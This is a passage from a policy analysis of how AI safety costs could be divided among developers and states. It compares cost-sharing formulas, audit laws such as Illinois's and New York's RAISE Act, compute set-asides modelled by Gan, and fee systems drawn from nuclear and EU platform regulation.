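Suppose three parties have annual incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and each pays a third. The richest pays $3,000 and the poorest only $300. But if nobody can survive on less than $750 a year, the poorest party is left with too little to live on, at $600, while the other two still have plenty.

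Exempting the first $750 of each income solves the problem. The three bases become $8,250, $2,250 and $150, and to raise the same $4,300, the parties pay about $3,331, $908 and $61. The poorest keeps $839, enough to survive, and the richest pays 37 per cent of its income, up from 33 per cent. Shue also defends a guaranteed minimum for those at the bottom, which is another reason to exempt that minimum from any charge.

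The usual base for states is national income, and the United Nations already uses an adjusted version of it to divide its budget. Choosing a base for companies is harder. Revenue is easy to check, but a company with high revenue can still lose money. Profit comes closer to what a company can spare, but accountants have more room to adjust it, and an unprofitable company may hold billions from investors.

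According to Shue, critics of taking more from those who earn more usually raise only one objection, that it discourages them from earning. Shue replies that a fair arrangement need not be the one with the best incentives, and that those who raise the objection often assume output should be as large as possible. Some regulators might welcome slower growth in AI, but a charge on revenue slows growth by discouraging sales of safe products as well as dangerous ones.

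A more serious problem is that ability to pay cannot determine who should pay. A supermarket chain may have more money than an AI start-up, but that does not mean it should pay for testing the start-up's model. Shue's principle applies only among parties who are already bound to contribute, so another principle is needed to determine who they are.

### Equal shares and past use

If three companies share a bill equally, each pays a third. Calculating the shares requires only the number of companies, so no auditor has to look at anyone's accounts. Equal shares make sense for costs that are the same for every developer, such as keeping its entry in a register.

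The obvious difficulty with equal shares is deciding who counts as one party. Climate writers who argue for equal shares usually mean equal emissions for each person, which gives a populous country more than a small one. An equal charge for each person would be harsh on poor countries. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) cites UN figures that put average income at $69,117 in Iceland and $688 in South Sudan. A charge of $7 a head would take about 1 per cent of an average income in South Sudan and a hundredth of 1 per cent in Iceland. Defenders can reply that simplicity is worth some unfairness when the sums are small. A modest flat fee combined with a larger variable charge keeps most of that simplicity.

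Past use is the base for grandfathering, which means giving out free permits in proportion to what each party used before. The formula is the same as for a bill, except that a larger share is now good news:

free permits = all permits × (the party's past use ÷ everyone's past use)

The moral case is that companies signed long contracts and built data centres expecting the old rules to continue, so a government that suddenly withdraws permission to use them imposes a loss they could not have planned for. The political case is that the largest users are often best able to block a new law.

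But grandfathering gives the most to those who contributed the most to the problem, and it makes newcomers buy what established companies receive free. In climate policy, it would give small allowances to countries that emitted little because they were poor. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) tests five principles for sharing emission cuts against the norms of the UN climate convention, which protect development in poor countries. Only two principles pass, and both require very deep cuts. Companies that invested expecting to continue as before have a real claim, but it is temporary because contracts end and chips wear out. A government could respect that claim by cutting the free allocation by a fifth of its original amount each year until it reaches zero.

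### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" combines contribution with ability to pay. States adopted it for the global environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It means that every state has a duty to act, but some must do more. Developed countries acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

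The UN climate convention of the same year added the words "respective capabilities" and left out the reference to different contributions. States have argued ever since about whether past emissions count. The answer matters a great deal because developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent.

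In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice answered that past and present contributions both count, along with states' current capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani considers this a significant step but points out that the court was cautious elsewhere. When the court described how much care a state must take to prevent harm, it relied mainly on capabilities and did not explain what past emissions add. It also held that the principle helps in interpreting existing obligations but creates no new ones by itself.

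Written as a formula, the principle looks like this, with *w* as a number between 0 and 1:

share = *w* × share of contribution + (1 − *w*) × share of capability

Neither the treaties nor the court's opinion contains a value for *w*. A state with high past emissions will want it close to 0 and a poor state with low emissions may want it close to 1, so agreeing on the principle leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

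Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would stop them industrialising, and compare that fear with the same countries' worry about AI safety rules. The clearest attempt to apply the principle to AI risk is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). The group that wrote it had mostly Chinese contributors, with leaders from Beijing and Cambridge. The paper proposes that countries share responsibility according to their level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly their ability to regulate. Companies at the technological frontier would have to assess and manage the risks of their own models.

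All three criteria for countries concern capability. Contribution matters only through the duty on leading developers, and the authors give neither weights nor a way to measure any of the criteria. They want differentiation because developing countries bear heavy compliance costs under rules they hardly influence. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Relative to average incomes, AI chips can also cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones.

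China negotiates on climate as a developing country but has leading AI companies, so it would owe much more if shares were based on technological capacity than if they were based on income per person. On a similar question, the International Court of Justice said that a country's status as developed or developing can change over time. An AI agreement with a fixed list of developing countries would soon lead to disputes over which countries belong on it.

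In *Common but Different Futures*, Ray (2021) also applies the principle to AI, urging developing countries to use it when they negotiate over AI's climate costs, such as emissions from data centres. A country could owe a large share of those costs because it hosts many data centres, but a small share of the costs of AI safety because it trains no frontier models.

### Three companies and one bill

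The following example is invented. Companies A, B and C have to share a cost of $900 million.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, units | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Revenue | $40 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Risk weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Company A uses the most compute but has strong safeguards, B has the most revenue, and C is small and careless. The risk-weighted division multiplies each company's compute by its risk weight, which gives 25, 30 and 40, or 95 in total, so C pays 40/95 of the bill. The other divisions use the same formula but replace risk-weighted compute with another measure.

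| Base | A pays, $ million | B pays, $ million | C pays, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Compute | 450 | 270 | 180 |
| Revenue | 360 | 450 | 90 |
| Revenue above $10 billion | 386 | 514 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted compute | 237 | 284 | 379 |

With the same accounts and computers, C pays nothing under one formula and more than anyone else under another. Each company pays the most under at least one base. The companies will also disagree about what is fair, since A pays least if shares are based on risk-weighted compute, B if they are based on plain compute, and C if they are based on revenue with an exemption.

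Shue argued that common-sense principles of fairness all lead to the same conclusion about who should pay for the environment, because the countries that did the most damage also became rich. Company C breaks that pattern because it contributes the most to the risk and has the least money. If it has to pay $379 million, nearly 4 per cent of its revenue, it may close or move abroad. Exempting it would make its more careful competitors pay for dangers it creates. Exempting small companies from AI costs is therefore much harder to defend than exempting poor countries from climate costs.

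The result also depends heavily on the assessors. C pays the most only if its risk weight is above 1.5. At 1.5, B and C would each pay about $318 million, so a modest disagreement about C's safeguards could change C's payment by more than $60 million.

Grandfathering reverses the compute row, so the largest past user of compute receives the most instead of paying the most. Suppose the government hands out 90 free permits in proportion to past compute, and each permit would sell for $10 million. A receives 45 permits worth $450 million, B receives 27 worth $270 million and C receives 18 worth $180 million. These are the same sums that the companies would have owed with compute as the base.

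Another drawback of dividing a fixed bill is that large companies save less than small ones from the same cut in compute. If A cuts its compute from 50 units to 40, its bill falls from $450 million to $400 million. If C instead cuts 10 units, its bill falls from $180 million to $100 million. Because the total stays at $900 million, any cut raises the cost per unit, and a large company pays that higher cost on more remaining units.

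Safety improvements have a similar side effect. Suppose C strengthens its safeguards and its risk weight drops from 2 to 1. C saves $139 million a year, which is a strong incentive. But A's bill rises by $63 million and B's by $76 million, although the world has become safer and neither has done anything wrong. A fixed charge for each unit of risk-weighted compute would avoid this, but nobody would know in advance how much money it would raise.

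### How companies can shrink their base

Any base gives companies a reason to make it look smaller. With a fixed total, whatever one company escapes lands on the others.

Compute is easy to meter, but defining which compute counts is hard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether to count only the main training run or also later improvements and everyday use. Suppose the rule counts only training, and A shifts 20 of its 50 units from training to letting its finished models work longer on each question. The counted units become 30 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. A's bill falls by $112.5 million, while B pays $67.5 million more and C pays $45 million more, even though total compute has not changed. Christoph warns that a developer could also split its work into pieces that each stay below a threshold. Counting all compute under common control would prevent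 both tactics, but it would also charge companies for serving customers with harmless products.

Exemptions give companies a reason to split. If B divided its business into five subsidiaries with revenue of $10 billion each, none of them would exceed the exemption. B would pay nothing, C would still pay nothing and A would owe the entire $900 million. Equal shares give companies a reason to merge. If B and C merged, they would pay $450 million together instead of $600 million. Regulators can prevent companies from avoiding payment by splitting if they treat companies with the same owner as one payer, but they have no similarly simple way to deal with a genuine merger.

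Revenue has a different weakness, which is that AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software can claim that customers are paying for the software and get the assistant free. If the rule counts only AI revenue, accountants will argue about how much that is. Counting all revenue avoids that argument, but then a company with a large business outside AI pays too much.

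Risk weights are the most useful base but probably the easiest to manipulate, because they rest on judgement. A developer can look for a lenient assessor, prepare its model for known tests, or promise safeguards that it later relaxes. Random checks would help, as would having the regulator choose and pay the assessors. Christoph concedes that banking regulators face the same trade-off between what they can measure and what banks can manipulate, but argues that an imperfect price is better than none.

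Before the law takes effect, a company that expects grandfathering, which bases allocations on past use, has a reason to run its chips more in the year that will set its allocation. The government can prevent this by choosing a year that ended before anyone proposed the rule, although newer companies may then have no record. Measuring benefit creates a worse problem if it relies on what the parties report, since every state would have a reason to claim that it gains little from protection.

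One advantage of the fixed total is that it gives B and C a reason to challenge A's figures, since A's savings are added to their bills. They can only do this if they are allowed to see the figures. Compute records reveal a lot about a company's plans, however, so an independent auditor may have to check them for everyone.

### Why negotiators mix formulas

A common answer to these weaknesses is to use several bases at once. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) recommended three criteria for sharing the work of cutting emissions, one of which was responsibility for the emissions.

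If half of the three companies' $900 million bill depends on risk-weighted compute and half on revenue, A pays about $298 million, B $367 million and C $234 million. C pays substantially for its carelessness, but much less than the $379 million that might ruin it. C would be the largest payer again only if risk-weighted compute determined more than 79 per cent of the bill.

Mixing also makes gaming less profitable. If only half of the bill depends on compute, the trick that saved A $112.5 million saves it about $56 million. It might still be worth doing, but a company would also have to manipulate its revenue to get the full effect, and different auditors may check the two figures.

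Instead of averaging the two shares, negotiators could multiply each company's risk-weighted compute by its revenue and divide the costs in proportion to the product. A would then pay $310 million, B $466 million and C only $124 million. Averaging is safer because multiplication favours any party that scores low on either measure. A developer that gives away a dangerous model and has no revenue, for example, would owe nothing.

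A mixed formula is also easier to sign, because each side can point to the part that reflects its idea of fairness. But no theory justifies a particular set of weights, such as half for revenue rather than a third, so the parties will bargain over the weights as they would have bargained over the bill. They are more likely to agree before they know which formula favours them. Companies that set the weights before assessors publish the first risk scores, and then keep them fixed for several years, have less reason to fight over small differences.

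## Requiring developers to pay for their own safety work

A government can avoid most arguments about cost-sharing formulas by making each developer pay for its own safety work. Each company hires its own auditor or sets aside some of its own compute, so there is no shared bill to divide. But audited companies then pay their own examiners, and a company that sets aside compute for safety may take it from the compute that serves its customers.

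### Audits and who pays for them

Illinois passed the first American law that makes frontier developers undergo independent audits. From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require independent audits, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The EU already requires them for very large online platforms.

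The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The payment can't depend on what the auditor finds, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

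Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

The audit is also limited to checking compliance with the law, and much of the law requires developers to write a safety plan and follow it. The plan has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer decides how much to promise on each topic, so a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

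The White House Accord has no legal force. It has four layers of oversight: a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Two signatories could therefore both report successful audits after very different examinations.

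Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas an annual auditor might arrive months after its release. But no law stops either company from withdrawing its offer.

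Anthropic has also proposed a federal law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that the company showed to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, again only if the payment did not depend on the outcome. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from certain causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

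Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on third-party audits. It could therefore displace the Illinois audits. Developers would gain from a single set of rules because they now face what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a patchwork of state laws. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the bill is an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

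| Arrangement | Binding? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| White House Accord | No | Each company | Presumably each company |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Each company | Left to the companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Only if Congress passes it | Unclear, but evaluators must register | The developer may pay |

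### When the examined company pays

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that evaluators would have a conflict of interest if companies paid their salaries. The article doesn't mention that the draft forbids making payment depend on the result of the evaluation. That rule, which Illinois also has, prevents the crudest form of the conflict, but an auditor still has reason to please a client who can replace it.

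Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report leads the developer to hire someone else, the auditor keeps this year's fee but loses $5 million in expected profit. An auditor with hundreds of clients might accept that loss to protect its reputation. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them can't easily replace one.

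One possible remedy is pooled payment, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This prevents a developer from disputing the hours or demanding a cheaper, shallower audit. But if the developer still chooses its auditor, a harsh report can cost that auditor $5 million in future work.

Letting the regulator assign the auditor helps more than pooling audit fees, even if the developer still pays the bill. The auditor's future work then depends on the regulator, which usually wants to hear about problems, though it may not if it also has the job of promoting the national AI industry. Pooling can even make things worse, because it brings back the problem of how to divide costs. If four developers contribute equally and one keeps such poor records that its audit costs an extra $3 million, the other three pay $2.25 million of that. It is probably best for the regulator to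 assign the auditor and set the hourly rate, while each developer pays for the hours its own audit takes.

Having the regulator assign auditors works only if enough firms qualify to give it a choice. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety, many of whom work for the developers. A simpler alternative is to appoint each auditor for a single fixed term, say four years, with no dismissal or renewal. The auditor's findings then cannot affect how long it keeps the client, although developers may still choose firms with a reputation for leniency.

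Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Desai (2026) raises this point about the White House Accord in *Schellman CEO*, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements. A regulator could repeat a random sample of audits, much as tax authorities check a random sample of tax returns.

Who sees the findings also matters. In Illinois, the report goes to the developer, which may remove trade secrets and security details before passing it to the state. Anthropic's draft is stronger here because evaluators would report the most serious risks directly to the government. It would be stronger still if they also had to report less serious failures.

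### Small developers and thresholds

If an audit costs every developer $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent. Illinois addresses smaller developers' heavier burden by exempting those with revenue of $500 million or less.

The exemption creates a sudden jump in costs at the revenue threshold. A developer that expects to earn $502 million this year could delay $2 million of sales until January and save $5 million on next year's audit. Splitting the company would not help, because Illinois counts the revenue of affiliates under common control. The law also counts later modifications towards the compute threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by training a model in stages.

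However, a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company with $2 billion from investors could train a very capable model before it sells anything, and Illinois would not require an audit. Anthropic's framework for its bill closes this gap because, according to Baker Botts, it applies to any developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A regulator could also be allowed to order an audit of any smaller developer whose model does badly in safety tests. The audit requirement could also increase in steps, with a shorter audit every two years for medium-sized companies.

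### Minimum shares of compute

Developers can be required to reserve some of their own compute for safety research instead of paying outsiders. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Capability research, which produces stronger models, would get the rest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists this among the group's four options for slowing a frontier developer, along with a temporary pause and a ceiling on risk, for example 1 per cent a month for each company. To enforce the minimum shares, inspectors would have to check how developers classify their compute, and developers would have to publish their safety research.

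Requiring developers to spend a percentage of their resources on safety seems fairer to small developers than a flat fee, because the amount grows with the company. But some experiments need a minimum amount of hardware. At 5 per cent, a developer with a million chips would set aside 50,000 for safety research, and one with 2,000 chips would set aside only 100. The smaller company might do more good by paying a fee towards shared research.

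The minimum share of compute for customers matters as much as the minimum for safety, because together they determine whether the compute for safety comes from research or from customers. A developer might use 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. If a law requires 15 per cent for safety but sets no minimum for customers, the developer can take the extra 10 percentage points from customers and keep research at 50 per cent. If the law also reserves 45 per cent for customers, research has to fall to 40 per cent.

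### Should customers or research give up the compute?

Gan uses the same starting split to compare these two sources of compute. The model covers the 18 months of development that end with AI surpassing human scientists. A regulator chooses how to divide the compute so as to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits:

- **The service budget** limits what customers lose, in the main case to 11.5 per cent of their service over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth.
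- **The deadline** limits delay. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so each further chip adds less. If customers give up all the compute and their share stays constant, the service budget determines how much they keep:

45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35.2%

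The remaining 9.8 points go to safety, which rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent. In Gan's scenario this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

For the same loss to customers, a developer achieves more by concentrating safety work at the beginning. The best such schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute devoted to safety, returns to 5 per cent halfway through the range of capability, and lowers the probability to 51 per cent. Early safety research protects every later model, and customers lose less at that stage because the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

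If the developer takes compute from capability research instead, each percentage point delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety research more time, so a point taken from capability research lowers the danger by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.

However, customers would then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when research ends. The table starts from the constant split of 50, 14.8 and 35.2 per cent and shows how the comparison depends on the share of compute customers can use after research ends.

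| Customers' share of compute after completion | Immediate rise in the value of service | Danger removed by research funding for the same loss of service (customer funding = 100) | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 64% | 74 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 34% | 100 | Equal |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 13% | 133 | Capability research |

The funding threshold is therefore 63.5 per cent. If more than that share of compute would reach customers after completion, customers lose less by giving up some of their compute now. If less would, the developer should slow its research instead. Chips built for training might not suit customers' needs, in which case a lower share is more realistic.

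The threshold depends heavily on how fast extra service loses value. If the value of service is only the fourth root of compute, a faster decline than Gan assumes, the threshold rises above 100 per cent and research is always the better source of compute. If the value is compute to the power of three quarters, the threshold falls to 43 per cent and customers are the better source in both of Gan's main cases. A larger service budget also favours taking compute from research, because customers who have already given up a lot lose more value with each further chip.

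### The probabilities are assumptions

Gan takes the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it from data, and treats it as the upper end of a range. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same kind of early safety spending lowers it to 14 per cent.

These two results share an assumption, so they are not separate evidence that the policy works. Gan converts each probability *P* into a total hazard *H* over the whole period, using the formula *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). The hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the probability falls from 75 to 51 per cent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when the probability falls from 25 to 14 per cent. It almost halves both times because Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would lower the 75 per cent probability to 40 per cent, and then assumed the same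 proportional effect in the milder case.

If safety research is less productive than that, the policy achieves less. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. Relaxing that assumption barely changes the funding threshold, which stays below 67 per cent, but most of the catastrophe risk could then come after completion. The model is therefore more useful for comparing sources of compute than for predicting how many percentage points of risk a law would remove.

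### What one company's accounts suggest

Gan also applies the funding rule to Anthropic's accounts. At most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73 per cent went to research, development, internal use and free users. According to the model, capability research is the better source of compute for safety work whenever it takes more than 64 per cent of the total, even if customers could use every freed chip. This is because losing one percentage point of compute delays a large research programme only slightly but affects customers more when their share is small. On these accounts, Anthropic should slow its capability research to free compute for extra safety work.

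That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 73 and 64 suggests, because the 73 per cent includes free use of Claude. The narrower estimate from Tom's Hardware, which covers training, research and internal use, is about 66 per cent of compute spending. Subtracting the roughly 4 per cent of all compute that goes to safety leaves 62 per cent, just below the point at which the answer changes. That estimate is a minimum, so the true share may be higher, but it also includes everyday use of Claude by staff. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the capability share separately.

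The best place to take safety compute from can change quickly or differ between companies. Anthropic's 2025 accounts show that at least 62 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research that year. A law requiring every developer to take safety compute from the same place would therefore suit some companies better than others.

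### What competitors do in response

The funding model has only one developer, which obeys the regulator. In Gan's companion paper on three companies racing each other, developers can change their research share after a law raises their safety share.

| Safety share required of every company | Research share they choose | Left for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
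| 10% | 59% | 31% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% |

The duty still lowers the risk, but the companies race faster, which undoes part of the benefit. Customers also lose much more than the safety work requires. When the safety share rises by 5 points, customers' share falls by 14, and the other 9 points go to capability research. In the last row customers get nothing, which no company that depended on their payments would choose. Companies in the model cut customers' share this far because they earn nothing from customers during the race, so real developers would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

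A minimum share for customers would limit this response. With 45 per cent reserved for customers and 10 per cent for safety, research could not exceed 45 per cent. This is a strong reason to adopt the AI Futures Project's two minimum shares together.

Better safety techniques can also lead companies to speed up, which offsets some of the benefit. If each month of safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed, but to only 66 per cent once companies responded to the lower danger by moving faster. Audits that only make safety work more effective could therefore achieve less than their designers expect. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord, whose audits may improve safety but leave the reward for arriving first unchanged.

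A common limit on capability research reduces the risk much more. With a 25 per cent safety share and the research share that is best for the companies jointly, the probability of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent when they race, but this requires a very long delay. At the original 5 per cent safety share, a common limit that delays the finish by at most 12 months still cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

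If only one of the three companies cuts its research almost to zero, it reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as all three would by making the same cut. Its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. The company would also give up most of its chance of winning the commercial prize, so it has good reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone.

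With two companies in the model instead of three, the race is slower and the risk falls to 53 per cent. A costly duty that drove one frontier developer out of business could therefore reduce the risk, although customers would have fewer suppliers. This does not justify burdening small companies in general, because the model includes only equal rivals at the frontier, which most small developers are not.

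Companies can't agree on a common limit by themselves without legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless. A company could also break a private agreement in secret and gain a lead. If a government set the limit by law, companies would face less legal risk, but the government would still need to inspect how each company used its chips.

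## Charging developers fees and taxes for shared work

A developer can pay for an audit of its own model, but it has little reason to pay for work that helps its rivals just as much. Such work includes running a government office that checks safety plans, building tests that several regulators can use, and publishing safety research. Donors fund some of this work, and governments have to fund the rest by charging developers or using general taxation.

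### Three kinds of charge

A cost-recovery fee pays for a particular regulator and raises no more than the regulator spends. A revenue tax raises money for whatever the legislature chooses. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to change behaviour. It is set equal to the harm an activity does to others, so that the company responsible treats that harm as its own cost.

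Suppose an oversight office costs $50 million a year and developers' combined annual revenue is $200 billion. A fee that covers the office's costs would take 0.025 per cent of that revenue. A 3 per cent revenue tax would raise $6 billion, or 120 times as much.

A Pigouvian tax depends on neither figure. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a fifth of the harm paid for two rounds of safety research when four were worth their cost. A tax equal to the other four fifths of the harm would lead it to pay for all four rounds. But a tax that succeeds in changing behaviour is an unreliable way to fund a regulator, because it brings in less money as the harm falls, while the regulator's staff still need their salaries.

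Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on AI can correct harmful activity, redistribute costs and gains, and fund oversight. Companies already know how to file tax returns, and governments have staff to audit them. The US Congress can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, while opponents can often make other bills require a larger one. Faivre and Cen want taxes to supplement other rules, and they doubt that taxes are a good way to address harms to people's rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

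### New York's unfinished formula

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges a cost-recovery fee to developers above the compute and revenue thresholds that Illinois uses for audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither the earlier drafts nor California's similar law included such a charge.

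The companies have to cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the act "in pro rata shares". "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not say in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and four developers have revenues of $40 billion, $40 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $3 million. If they split it by revenue, they pay $4.8 million, $4.8 million, $1.8 million and $600,000, so the smallest company pays five times as much under equal shares as it does under shares based on revenue.

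The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, can settle the question by regulation. The companies must register with it by the day the act takes effect, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A developer that fails to file the required statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a company of this size. If a developer pays late, the office can demand an amount equal to the assessment owed. A stronger incentive is that no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share.

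The fee pays only for administering the act, so DIGIT cannot use it to fund a general safety research programme. New York has set up a separate centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that $55 million in donations and capital supports the centre. Developers will therefore pay for the officials, but much of the technical expertise depends on other funding.

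A proposed revision to the act could change both the total cost and the number of companies sharing it. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would extend the act to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded companies that have not yet sold much. The bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research carried out by AI. DIGIT would have more to read, which would probably raise its costs.

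### How the US bills its nuclear industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other uses of nuclear material, has a much more detailed fee system. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires it to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, except for certain activities, including developing rules for advanced reactors. Taxpayers fund that work so that today's operators do not have to pay for rules that will apply to their future competitors.

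The NRC first charges by the hour for work that serves one company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. In 2025 the standard rate was a little over $300 an hour. It then divides the remaining costs among classes of licence holders, such as power reactors and fuel factories, and charges each holder an annual fee. For a class of similar licence holders, the calculation is:

annual fee = (costs of regulating the class − hourly fees from the class) ÷ number of licence holders in the class

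Suppose regulating ten reactors costs $90 million a year, and hourly fees cover $40 million of that. The operator of each reactor then owes $5 million a year, close to the actual fee in recent years. The fee is the same for every large reactor but can be lower for a small modular reactor, depending on its capacity.

An AI regulator could copy this division between hourly and annual fees. A developer with poor records or a model that behaves strangely would take more of the inspectors' time and pay for it, without anyone having to calculate a risk weight. The annual fee would cover work that no single developer causes, such as writing common tests. However, hourly fees might discourage developers from asking the regulator for advice. They are also hard on start-ups. Congress responded to that problem in nuclear power with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which lowered the hourly rate for applicants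 with advanced reactor designs.

A fixed total also raises the fees of the remaining companies when others leave. If two of the ten reactors close and the shared costs stay at $50 million, the other eight owe $6.25 million each. Congress limited this effect by telling the NRC to keep the annual fee for operating reactors at or below its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. The effect would be larger in AI because there are far fewer frontier developers than American reactors. If there were five developers and one left, the others' annual fees would rise by a quarter.

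Ohio's utilities regulator has dealt with a similar risk from data centres, which need electricity companies to build expensive connections. As Faivre and Cen describe, large data centres must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to commit to several years of fees before it hires specialists to examine their models.

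### The EU's fee and its profit ceiling

The European Commission charges a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The fee applies to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the total among these services in proportion to their average monthly users. The first annual total, set in 2023, was about €45 million.

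Article 43 of the DSA limits what any company owes to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If a company's share exceeds its ceiling, the Commission moves the excess to the others. In this invented example, three companies share a bill of €40 million:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | 200 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Net income | €80 billion | €10 billion | A loss |
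| Share by users | €20 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Ceiling | €40 million | €5 million | €0 |
| Fee after moving the excess | €35 million | €5 million | €0 |

Company A has half the users but pays seven eighths of the €40 million bill. If its net income were below €70 billion, the three companies together could not legally be charged the full amount. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained that a loss-making platform pays nothing even if it has many users and needs a lot of supervision.

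This ceiling would be close to useless for frontier AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list of options for American lawmakers, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable. All three would therefore owe nothing, while profitable companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, would pay for the supervision of their rivals. A ceiling based on revenue would avoid this. At 0.05 per cent, a developer with revenue of $500 million could owe up to $250,000, and one with $50 billion up to $25 million. Companies with large investments but few sales would need a minimum fee or a ceiling based on research spending.

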